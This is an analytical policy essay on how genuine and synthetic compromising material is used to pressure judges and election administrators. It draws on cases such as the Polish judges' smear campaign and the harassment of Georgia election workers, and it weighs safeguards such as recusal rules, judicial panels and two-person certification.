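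An official may be able to have genuine footage removed without claiming that it is fake. The criminal offences exempt images that are "a matter of public concern", but the removal duty has no such exemption. Yury Skuratov, the Russian prosecutor general in the 1999 tape, could have used a law like this to have copies removed from social media, whether or not he was the man in the film. That might seem fair, since he was investigating the president's circle, but a minister filmed in bed with a contractor who had just won a tender could use it too.

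The law's defenders can reply that it covers only intimate images. The tape of Montesinos handing over $15,000 could have stayed online, as could any document or sound recording, and a moderator could easily see that the tape is not intimate. Newspapers' own sites are mostly outside the Act, and reporters can describe the minister's affair and publish the tender documents without showing the film. These arguments are good for most evidence of corruption, but weaker for a witness whose only evidence is an intimate film and who can publish it only on social media.

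Minnesota has banned the tools themselves, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026 to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but considers the ban far too broad. The federal removal duty rests on a different law and will remain even if the court strikes down the ban.

To limit misuse by its own staff, an institution could help officials request the removal of intimate images only, never of an article, a document or a voice recording. A lawyer acting for the official personally should send the requests, since a letter from a ministry might frighten a small site into deleting more than it has to. The lawyer could keep a log for an outside body to inspect, because the Act does not require platforms to publish the requests they receive. On Friday night the deputy minister's lawyer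 asks three platforms to remove the video, but not the posts in which people ask who wanted the pipeline.

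## Protecting judges

A judge targeted with synthetic compromising material has fewer ways to respond than a ministry official, who can often hand the decision to a substitute and let the ministry speak for her. A judge may decide a whole case alone, so anyone who can frighten or replace her can change the result. Stepping aside is usually sensible for an official, but for a judge it may be what the sender wants. Codes of conduct also generally stop judges from discussing pending cases in public. Private contact with one side is misconduct, so a judge who answers an anonymous message may have committed a real offence if the sender turns out to be a litigant.

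Most recorded threats to judges do not involve compromising material. In his year-end report for 2024, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, had investigated more than 1,000 serious threats against them in five years. That total does not count blackmail or smears separately. In Poland, prosecutors count 21 judges as victims of a single campaign involving compromising material, according to Polskie Radio's *Former Polish justice minister fined over misuse of judges' data* (2026). An earlier account put the number at about 50.

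Forgers have also used judges' faces. In November 2025 India's chief justice, B. R. Gavai, said during a hearing that he had seen morphed pictures of the judges. It is not clear from his remark how common such fakes are, or whether anyone has used one to demand a ruling. The Polish campaign is still the best guide to what an attacker with an easily made forgery might want from a court, although its known material was documents, rumours and insults, with no faked image or recording.

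### The Polish affair of 2019

The Law and Justice party (PiS), which governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, increased political control over the courts. The judges who objected included Krystian Markiewicz, head of the judges' association Iustitia, and Waldemar Żurek of Kraków, a former spokesman for the National Council of the Judiciary, which helps choose judges.

The justice ministry kept personnel files on judges in green folders. In November 2018 someone using a ministry internet address opened a Twitter account called KastaWatch, which published documents from the folders. According to ruleoflaw.pl's *Hater Scandal* (2024), data embedded in the pictures showed that someone had photographed the papers in a park near the ministry.

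Emilia Sz. ran another account, "Mała Emi" (Little Emi). Through her husband, Judge Tomasz Szmydt, who had worked at the ministry, she met members of a WhatsApp group of judges, some of whom were working to compromise critics of the government's changes. Arkadiusz Cichocki, a judge in the group, testified that it was called Kasta ("caste") and had more than 20 members, according to Radio Kraków's *Mała Emi, Kasta, sędziowie dobrozmianowi*. TVN24's *Poland's deputy justice minister quits amid trolling scandal* reported that messages published by the news site Onet appeared to show Emilia and the deputy justice minister, Łukasz Piebiak, discussing whether to send rumours about Markiewicz's private life anonymously to his home and to Iustitia's regional branches.

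The plan against Żurek also used the disciplinary system. On 5 July 2019 Przemysław Radzik, a judge who prosecuted disciplinary cases against other judges, emailed Piebiak a draft charge over an interview Żurek had given. Three days later Radzik sent Piebiak a colleague's list of other possible cases. It included Żurek's allowances, the sale of an old tractor, and his refusal to hear cases in a division to which his court president had moved him against his will. Within four minutes, Piebiak forwarded the list to the private address of the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, who has denied knowing about the campaign. Later that month Piebiak suggested "heating up the media on Żurek". A media adviser replied that they needed more information to avoid making him a martyr, and recommended using the allowances and the tractor.

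Some of this material was true. The personnel files were genuine, and the anti-corruption bureau had taken an interest in the tractor sale, though a tax check is not proof of an offence. But a court later ruled that Emilia's posts defamed and insulted Żurek. Liberties' *Polish Deputy Justice Minister Resigns Over Troll Campaign Allegations* describes the campaign as including "outright lies". Piebiak says the reports about him are false and manipulated. Markiewicz could not have rebutted a rumour about his private life without discussing it, whether or not it was true.

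### How it came out and what followed

As with the Montesinos tapes, the evidence came from an insider. Emilia fell out with her husband and with Cichocki and went to Onet, which published the story on 19 August 2019. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Piebiak resigned the next day and said he would sue the site for libel. Emilia said she was "ashamed" and estimated that the campaign had harmed about 20 judges, according to The Sun Daily's *Polish deputy justice minister resigns over judge trolling scandal*. Cichocki testified that Little Emi had also published intimate material about him in March 2019, when relations between them were tense.

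The ministry told Poland's data protection regulator, UODO, that an internal inquiry had found no breach. Prosecutors brought no charges while PiS was in power, and UODO spent years asking them for their findings. It received the evidence only in December 2024, a year after the government changed.

The first person convicted was Emilia, who had exposed the campaign. In March 2025 a court in Bochnia fined her 6,000 złoty for defaming and insulting Żurek, and an appeal court upheld the sentence. Radio Kraków's *Prawomocny wyrok dla Małej Emi za znieważenie Waldemara Żurka* reports that the judge found she had acted partly on information from members of the group and partly on her own initiative. Her lawyer argued that other people could have written the posts. Żurek said he took no satisfaction in the conviction of a whistleblower and wanted the organisers charged. Prosecutors had asked the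 Supreme Court to lift the immunity of four judges, and in February 2025 it refused in one case.

UODO's *Administrative fine imposed on the Minister of Justice* (2026) found that officials had used their access to the files for political and private purposes, and had passed data on judges' health, political opinions and memberships to people with no right to see it, including journalists. UODO fined the minister 100,000 złoty (about €23,600) for failing to protect the files and supervise access to them. The decision named only the office, which Żurek held by then, although Polskie Radio called it a fine on Ziobro.

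As minister, Żurek suspended Piebiak in June 2026, after Piebiak had returned to the bench. Żurek cited the affair and a separate investigation into a forged will, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Minister Żurek odsunął sędziego Piebiaka* (2026). The Supreme Court quashed the suspension for lack of sufficient grounds, Fiedorczuk reported on 2 July in *Porażka Żurka. Sąd Najwyższy uchylił zarządzenie ministra* (2026). Later that month a disciplinary officer charged Radzik and two other judges, according to Dobrzyński's *Nowe zarzuty w sprawie afery hejterskiej* ("New charges in the hate affair", 2026). The courts have still not decided who organised the campaign.

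### Removal and obedience

The published accounts mention no demand for money. The Bochni court found that Emilia wanted to help her husband's career and win the group's approval. The others chose judges who had opposed the government's changes, and the disciplinary cases let them punish those judges officially. Cichocki told the court that Żurek was meant to be a target for "various forces of the state". This pattern strongly suggests that the group aimed to silence other judges, since a judge who saw a colleague charged over an interview would hesitate to give one.

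The campaign did not silence Żurek. An accusation can do more harm when it reaches a cooperative disciplinary body, as the case of another Kraków judge, Beata Morawiec, suggests. She lost her post as a court president in 2017, then won a lawsuit that obliged the minister to apologise. In 2020 prosecutors accused her of offences including bribery. The Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber lifted her immunity, suspended her and cut her pay that October, then reversed itself on appeal in June 2021, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Court of Human Rights*, a summary of her case. Her accusers did not need a forgery, but in a similar system a cloned voice agreeing to take a bribe could create enough suspicion to start such a case, and the judge might spend months off the bench even if she won.

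Two precautions follow from the affair. A court service should log each time someone opens a judge's personnel file, and someone outside the ministry should read the log. Judges, like ministry staff, also need a reporting channel that bypasses their superiors, because Radzik and his colleague Michał Lasota, who wrote the list of cases against Żurek, both held senior court management posts until 2024.

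### When a judge should step aside

US federal law requires a judge to withdraw from any case in which her impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", and many other countries apply a similar test. Anyone can use a forged recording to raise questions about a judge's impartiality, so whether she must withdraw depends largely on whether those questions are reasonable.

American courts have faced a version of this problem with threats of violence. In *United States v. Greenspan* (1994), the FBI had information that a defendant had helped finance a plot to kill the judge due to sentence him. The judge brought the sentencing forward, and an appeals court held that he should have withdrawn from the case. It added that a judge need not withdraw when a defendant makes a threat in order to get a different judge. The same reasoning applies to forgeries, but a court will have little evidence of who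 made an anonymous fake or why. A litigant could even forge a crude smear so that the judge would blame the other side.

Suppose that 30 per cent of a court's judges would rule for a certain litigant and that the court assigns judges at random. The litigant publishes a fake of any judge in the other 70 per cent, she withdraws, and the court draws a replacement. If q is the share of favourable judges and n the number of fakes the litigant can use, the chance of ending up with a favourable judge is:

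1 − (1 − q)^(n + 1)

The table compares this with a panel of three judges who decide by majority. Each fake replaces one unfavourable member.

| Fakes available | Chance of winning before one judge | Chance of winning before a panel of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| One | 51% | 35% |
| Two | 66% | 47% |

Random assignment stops a litigant from choosing the replacement judge, but he can still escape a judge he dislikes. A panel of judges reduces the benefit of each fake but does not eliminate it. A strict rule on when judges must withdraw is more effective than either. In an invented example, if a fake removes a judge sitting alone only one time in ten, it raises the litigant's chance of winning from 30 per cent to about 32. Real judges are less predictable than this example assumes.

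A judge who never withdraws would be worse, because some recordings are genuine. The court can narrow the problem by asking what would follow if the material were true:

| What the material alleges | If it were true | What the court could do |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful affair, an illness or a debt unconnected with the case | She could still judge the case fairly | Keep her on it |
| A payment from one side, or a secret meeting with its lawyer | She would have to go | Have another judge decide after quick checks |
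| Anything, sent privately with a demand for a ruling | The pressure may be real even if the material is fake | Have another judge ask whether she can still decide freely |

Only the cases in the last two rows require much investigation. In the third row, the court should not replace the judge automatically, because a litigant who wanted the judge removed could send a threat demanding a ruling for the other side.

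### Comparing the safeguards

Courts have several ways to make the decision more credible, and most rest on reasoning.

| Safeguard | What it adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Telling both parties | Neither side learns of the material privately, and both can object early | Reasoning |
| Another judge decides on withdrawal | The person with most at stake does not rule on her own position | Polish examples that show it is workable |
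| A court spokesperson | The court can answer while the judge stays silent | Experiments on warnings, none of them about courts |
| Random assignment | Nobody can choose the replacement | The arithmetic above, and Montesinos's control over who heard cases in Peru's lower courts |
| Panels | One frightened or replaced judge cannot settle the case alone | The arithmetic above, though Montesinos bought a majority of a five-member court |

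Judges in the Polish affair have had to leave cases. In February 2025 *Aktualności Prokuratury Regionalnej*, the news page of the regional prosecutors (Prokuratura Regionalna we Wrocławiu), announced that a judge had been excluded from deciding one request to allow a prosecution. In August 2026 the president of a Supreme Court chamber removed Judge Barbara Skoczkowska from the panel considering Piebiak's possible suspension, because of doubts about her impartiality. Bojakowski (2026), in *Prezes Izby zakwestionowała bezstronność sędzi SN*, reported this as a small victory for Piebiak. She was apparently removed because she signs public appeals, and neither her removal nor the earlier exclusion was based on a forgery.

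Referring the question to another judge helps only if both sides accept that judge. In January 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully removed three disciplinary officers, including Radzik and Lasota. Żurek replied that the chamber that issued the ruling, created under PiS, was "improperly established", according to Notes from Poland's *Supreme Court rules Polish government unlawfully removed judicial officials* (2026). A country with a similar dispute could agree in advance on a list of judges from several courts and draw one by lot.

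Disclosure can also do harm. Parties need to know what the material alleges and whether anyone demanded a particular ruling, but they rarely need a copy of an intimate picture. If police are trying to trace the sender, the court may have to wait a day or two before telling the parties. A longer delay would be hard to defend, since a party who learns of the threat after losing will suspect it affected the ruling.

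Suppose a residents' group challenges a pipeline permit before a single judge. Four days before the hearing, a website posts a recording in which she seems to promise the pipeline company's lawyer that she will dismiss the case. She reports it at once, says nothing in public, and does not phone the lawyer to ask whether he remembers any such call. The court's spokesperson says another judge will decide before the hearing whether she stays on the case.

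The reviewing judge, drawn by lot from another court, sends both parties the recording and gives them a day to comment. The phone companies find no call between the accused judge's and the lawyer's numbers on the date given. Because the two could have used other phones, the reviewing judge also checks where each of them was, and finds that the accused judge was on the bench in open court at the time of the alleged call. He keeps her on the case and publishes his reasons.

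If the checks had left real doubt, he could have drawn two more judges to sit with her, where the law allows it. The residents would then have had a hearing on time, and a single forged recording could have changed at most one of the three votes. If the residents lose, they may still suspect her, but an appeal court can examine the phone records, the court log and his written reasons.

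## Protecting election administrators

An appeal court can correct a judge's ruling months later, but an election office must produce a result by a legal deadline. After administrators count the ballots, a board or senior official certifies the result, formally declaring the count complete and correct.

Someone who wants to change an election result could press an administrator to alter the count, but this is hard to hide where voters use paper ballots. It is easier for the administrator to postpone certification, refuse to sign, or resign when nobody else knows the procedures. An adversary who only wants the losing side to doubt the result may not need the administrator to do anything. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Rick Hasen, who directs a project on safeguarding democracy at UCLA, worried that the president might press officials to delay certifying close results,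 according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026).

### A week to certify

Suppose a county closes its polls at 20:00 on a Tuesday, and its board meets to certify the results 158 hours later, at 10:00 the following Tuesday. In between, someone posts a recording in which the election director seems to tell a colleague to lose ballot box 14. To check the claim, staff from both main parties can count the box by hand in 4 hours and compare the total with the polling place's own record. Collecting entry logs and camera footage takes 12 hours, getting an answer from the phone company takes 48, and getting a report from an outside voice examiner takes 72. These times are invented, and real ones could be longer.

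| Recording appears | Hours left | Checks that can finish |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 09:00 | 145 | All four |
| Saturday, 18:00 | 64 | Hand count, logs and footage, phone records |
| Monday, 18:00 | 16 | Hand count, logs and footage |
| Tuesday, 08:00 | 2 | None |

The examiner's report is the first check to become impossible, and the hand count is the last. The hand count is also enough for the board's decision, because the board certifies the count and not the director's honesty. If box 14 is there and holds the right number of ballots, the total is sound even if the recording is genuine, and someone else can deal with the director.

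No check can be finished in two hours, so the board needs a rule before it votes on certification. If it postpones whenever a recording appears, anyone can delay a result by releasing a fake. Where the law allows a later correction, the board could instead certify on the records it has and count the box that afternoon. A fake released the night before polling is harder to rebut, because most of the ballots that could disprove it haven't been cast yet.

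### Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss

The best-documented attack on election workers did not use AI. In November 2020 Wandrea "Shaye" Moss supervised the counting of postal ballots for Fulton County, Georgia, in an Atlanta arena, where her mother, Ruby Freeman, was a temporary worker. *Report of Investigation* (2023), from the Georgia Secretary of State's Office, reconstructs election night from the unedited security footage. At 22:29 Freeman put a box of ballots under a table while reporters were still in the room. Most of the staff left at 22:34, and the press and party observers left at 22:46. The elections director then telephoned a manager and asked the remaining staff to keep scanning. At 23:03 the staff took the sealed boxes out again.

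Donald Trump's campaign released a selectively edited version of the footage, according to Talking Points Memo's *Kanye West’s Publicist Reportedly Pressured Election Worker To Confess To Non-Existent Crime*. His lawyer Rudy Giuliani alleged that the women had pulled illegal ballots out of "suitcases" and scanned them several times. The video is a cheapfake because it paired genuine footage with a false explanation. Accusers also claimed to see a flash drive. According to Law & Crime, Moss told the congressional committee on the Capitol attack that the object was a ginger mint.

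An Instagram post in Freeman's name then appeared to confess to the fraud. FBI agents found a man who had opened an account in her name. He called the account a parody and said he had not written the confession but had seen it on another user's account on 4 December. In their conclusions, the investigators nonetheless treated him as the creator of the account that carried it, so it remains unclear who wrote it.

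By 8 December Freeman had received more than 500 emails and text messages. Strangers sent pizzas to her house and telephoned her neighbours to ask about her. Both women faced threats of violence (Bruggeman, 2023, *Georgia poll workers accused in Trump-backed conspiracy theories cleared of election fraud*). On 4 January 2021 a publicist who worked for the rapper Kanye West came to Freeman's door and told her to confess or go to jail within 48 hours, according to KSL's *Kanye West publicist pressed Georgia election worker to confess*. Freeman refused. Because the smear was already public, the publicist threatened her with jail rather than exposure. A false confession would have given the accusers the evidence they lacked.

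The state had good evidence early. On 8 December, teams from three agencies interviewed the staff separately and simultaneously, and the staff's accounts matched each other and the footage. A hand audit of every vote in Georgia and a recount had found no sign of fraudulent ballots. But the investigator's report is dated March 2023, and the State Election Board did not dismiss the case until 20 June 2023, more than two and a half years after the vote. The Georgia Secretary of State's Office called the allegations "unsubstantiated" in *State Election Board Clears Fulton County “Ballot Suitcase” Investigation* (2023), and added that the broadcaster One America News had settled with the women and retracted the claims on air.

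In December 2023 a jury ordered Giuliani to pay the women about $148 million for defaming them. According to Willkie (2023), the women's law firm, this included $75 million in punitive damages, $40 million for emotional distress and about $33 million for defamation. They probably received much less. Sisak (2025) reported that in a January 2025 settlement Giuliani kept his homes and belongings, paid an undisclosed sum and promised never to speak ill of the women again.

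The official findings did not end suspicion of Fulton County. On 28 January 2026 the FBI seized more than 650 boxes of its 2020 ballots and records. NPR's *The FBI seizure of Georgia 2020 election ballots relies on debunked claims* (2026) found that the FBI's affidavit left out state findings that undercut many of the allegations. In April the Justice Department demanded the identities of thousands of people who had worked on that election. A judge blocked the demand, warning that it could discourage people from taking part in future elections. The county had made mistakes. AJC reports that it scanned more than 3,000 ballots twice during the recount, and state officials could not tell whether it had also counted them twice. Trump lost Georgia by nearly 12,000 votes. By September the Justice Department had released no evidence of wrongdoing.

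### Threats and departures

The newest figures on threats come from the *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026) by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy group. The center invited 8,760 local officials to answer online between 27 January and 26 February 2026, and 834 did. Of these, 32 per cent had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, compared with 38 per cent in the previous year's survey (Brennan Center, 2025) and 36 per cent the year before that (Brennan Center, 2024). In 2026, 14 per cent of respondents reported a threat, and 65 per cent of those had received one in person, most often at the office (Brennan Center, *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support*, 2026).

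The fall since 2025 may not mean that the job is safer. The 2024 survey asked whether officials had ever faced such treatment, and the later surveys seem to have done the same. The share who say yes to that question can fall only if different people answer, perhaps because some of the worst-treated officials have left. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people with a bad experience may have been more or less willing to answer than others. The published results give no figure for compromising material, though 63 per cent of respondents worried that AI would make their work harder or more dangerous.

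The survey did not count departures, but more than half of the officials feared that threats would make it harder to keep or recruit staff. Turnover among chief local election officials rose from 28 per cent in 2004 to 41 per cent in 2024, the highest in at least 25 years, according to OPB's *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (2025). An earlier version of the same research, described in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover*, showed a steady climb over two decades and only a slight extra rise after 2020. Threats therefore probably explain only a small part of the long-term trend. Officials now have less experience on average, so more of them will face their first crisis having certified few results.

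### Fakes of officials and fakes of candidates

The best-documented synthetic material of the 2026 midterms attacked candidates. The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political ads costing $137 million by 11 October, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs to smear two Democratic candidates for the Senate. The Slovak recording of 2023 also targeted a candidate. A county clerk usually lacks the campaign staff and supporters who can help a candidate answer a fake. A fake of a clerk may also circulate only in local online groups, where a count of paid advertising would miss it, so the lack of well-known American cases is poor evidence that such fakes are rare.

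Honduras's National Electoral Council has three members, one from each of the largest parties, and their quarrels had paralysed it by October 2025. On 29 October, a month before the general election, the attorney general announced an investigation of one member, Cossette López. He accused her of plotting to manipulate the result and cited an audio recording, which López disputed, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Ten days before the vote, prosecutors said they were certain that the files were authentic, according to MercoPress (2025).

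Nobody has publicly established that the López recordings were synthetic. But the institution that declared them authentic was also accusing her, and it announced its finding too late for a careful second opinion before polling day. Even an outside examiner may not settle such a dispute. Graudio Forensics' *Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio* (2026), a report published in Honduras that may concern a different recording, puts the probability of a synthetic voice at 72 per cent but rules out a firm conclusion without the original files and the recording device. International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, concluded from the Honduran election that protection depends on the political parties' commitment as much as on technical capacity.

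### Drills, web addresses and reporters

In December 2023 officials from all 15 of Arizona's counties met in Mesa for a two-day tabletop exercise, a discussion of how to respond to an invented crisis. A video of Adrian Fontes, the secretary of state, welcomed them. The organisers revealed that it was a deepfake only after the two days were over, according to the Washington Examiner's *Arizona election officials trained to prepare for deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). Fontes led the exercise himself, which makes the deepfake more acceptable than one of an unwitting employee. The Brennan Center and the Elections Group, a consultancy, helped design parts of the exercise, and the organisers later produced a training document, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024).

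In May 2024 Arizona ran a role-playing exercise in which journalists acted as election officials. A speaker used a reporter's public LinkedIn profile to generate a picture of him in an orange prison jumpsuit, with a false story of fraud and a New York Times watermark, according to News From The States' *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery*. Reporters who have seen this may be slower to publish a leaked picture of an election clerk.

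The Arizona exercise won a federal award, but no published result shows that it improved anyone's response. The organisers could have asked how many participants had suspected the welcome video. A better test would be to run the drill in half of a state's counties, send every county the same mock recording a few months later, and time how long each takes to find the relevant ballots and reach a reporter.

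An official web address, such as one ending in .gov in the United States, helps voters recognise a real office. In January 2026 the security company Check Point found about 1,300 newly registered addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" (PBS News, *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats*, 2026). Many of these may be harmless, but the FBI has warned of fake voter registration pages (Markovic, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, 2026). An official address also gives the office a place to publish its answer to a fake recording where reporters already know to look, though it cannot stop the recording from spreading on social media.

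Reporters and election offices should exchange phone numbers before the vote, because either side may be dealing with an impostor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under the names of seven invented journalists (Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). Voters cannot rely on a chatbot to check a recording of the county clerk, since Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center found that most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-generated media, even their own, although they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. India's election commission discussed deepfakes with more than 260 of its media officers in July 2026 (ANI, *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation*, 2026). No study seems to have measured whether official addresses, press contacts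 or such training reduce the harm from a fake.

### Two signatures and a paper record

Two-person control means that no one can complete a sensitive step alone. It makes a false result harder to force, but it can make a correct one easier to block. Suppose an attacker targets every official whose approval is needed and has a 10 per cent chance of making each one obey, independently of the others. Requiring two officials instead of one cuts the chance of forcing a false result from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, because both must obey. It also raises the chance of blocking a correct result from 10 per cent to 19 per cent, because either official can withhold approval.

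| Who must sign | Chance of forcing a false result | Chance of blocking a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 10% |
| Two officials, both required | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| A majority of a board of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If two officials must both sign a result, an attacker can block a correct one by compromising either of them. If each official independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of a block is 19 per cent. Naming a third person who can sign in place of either cuts it to about 3 per cent. The attacker's odds are better if the officials share a weakness, such as loyalty to the same party leader or fear of the same prosecutor. Vladimiro Montesinos bribed several members of Peru's elections board, and a larger board would not have stopped him if he could afford to bribe more members.

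Paper records let other people check the work of those who sign them. In Fulton County, each ballot box carried a form with the number of ballots inside. Staff checked the seal numbers before opening the box, then one group cut open the envelopes and another took out the ballots and counted them again. If a coerced worker had removed ballots, the new count would not have matched the form. Paper ballots are now nearly universal in the United States, according to the Brennan Center (2026).

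The Georgia audit is good evidence that paper ballots can disprove a false accusation about a count, though it did not persuade everyone. The ballots help only while the election office has them. Weeks after the Fulton seizure, the sheriff of Riverside County, California, who was running for governor, seized more than 650,000 ballots from a 2025 election, citing unsubstantiated claims of irregularities. A seizure like that between polling day and certification would prevent the four-hour count of box 14. Offices can keep copies of batch totals and seal numbers elsewhere, and a state's attorney general can explain in advance what police must show a judge before they take ballots.

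### Less help from Washington

American election offices used to get much of their security advice from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It briefed them on foreign interference and inspected the physical security of their buildings. The federal government cut this work deeply in 2025 and had not restored it by spring 2026. In the Brennan Center's survey, 75 per cent of officials said their state or local government had provided nothing extra to replace it. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening.

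Some officials now also fear the federal government. In the same survey, 45 per cent worried about politically motivated investigations of election officials. A clerk who receives a forged recording and a demand to delay certification might hesitate to call the FBI if its agents are already asking about a past election. She needs a second contact, such as the state police or the secretary of state's security officer, and a lawyer the office has already hired.

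States can replace some of what CISA did. Fontes told the US Senate that Arizona had hired a chief information security officer solely for elections and begun monthly security meetings. Counties can compare threats at such meetings, but during certification week they will also need a shared phone line staffed at night.
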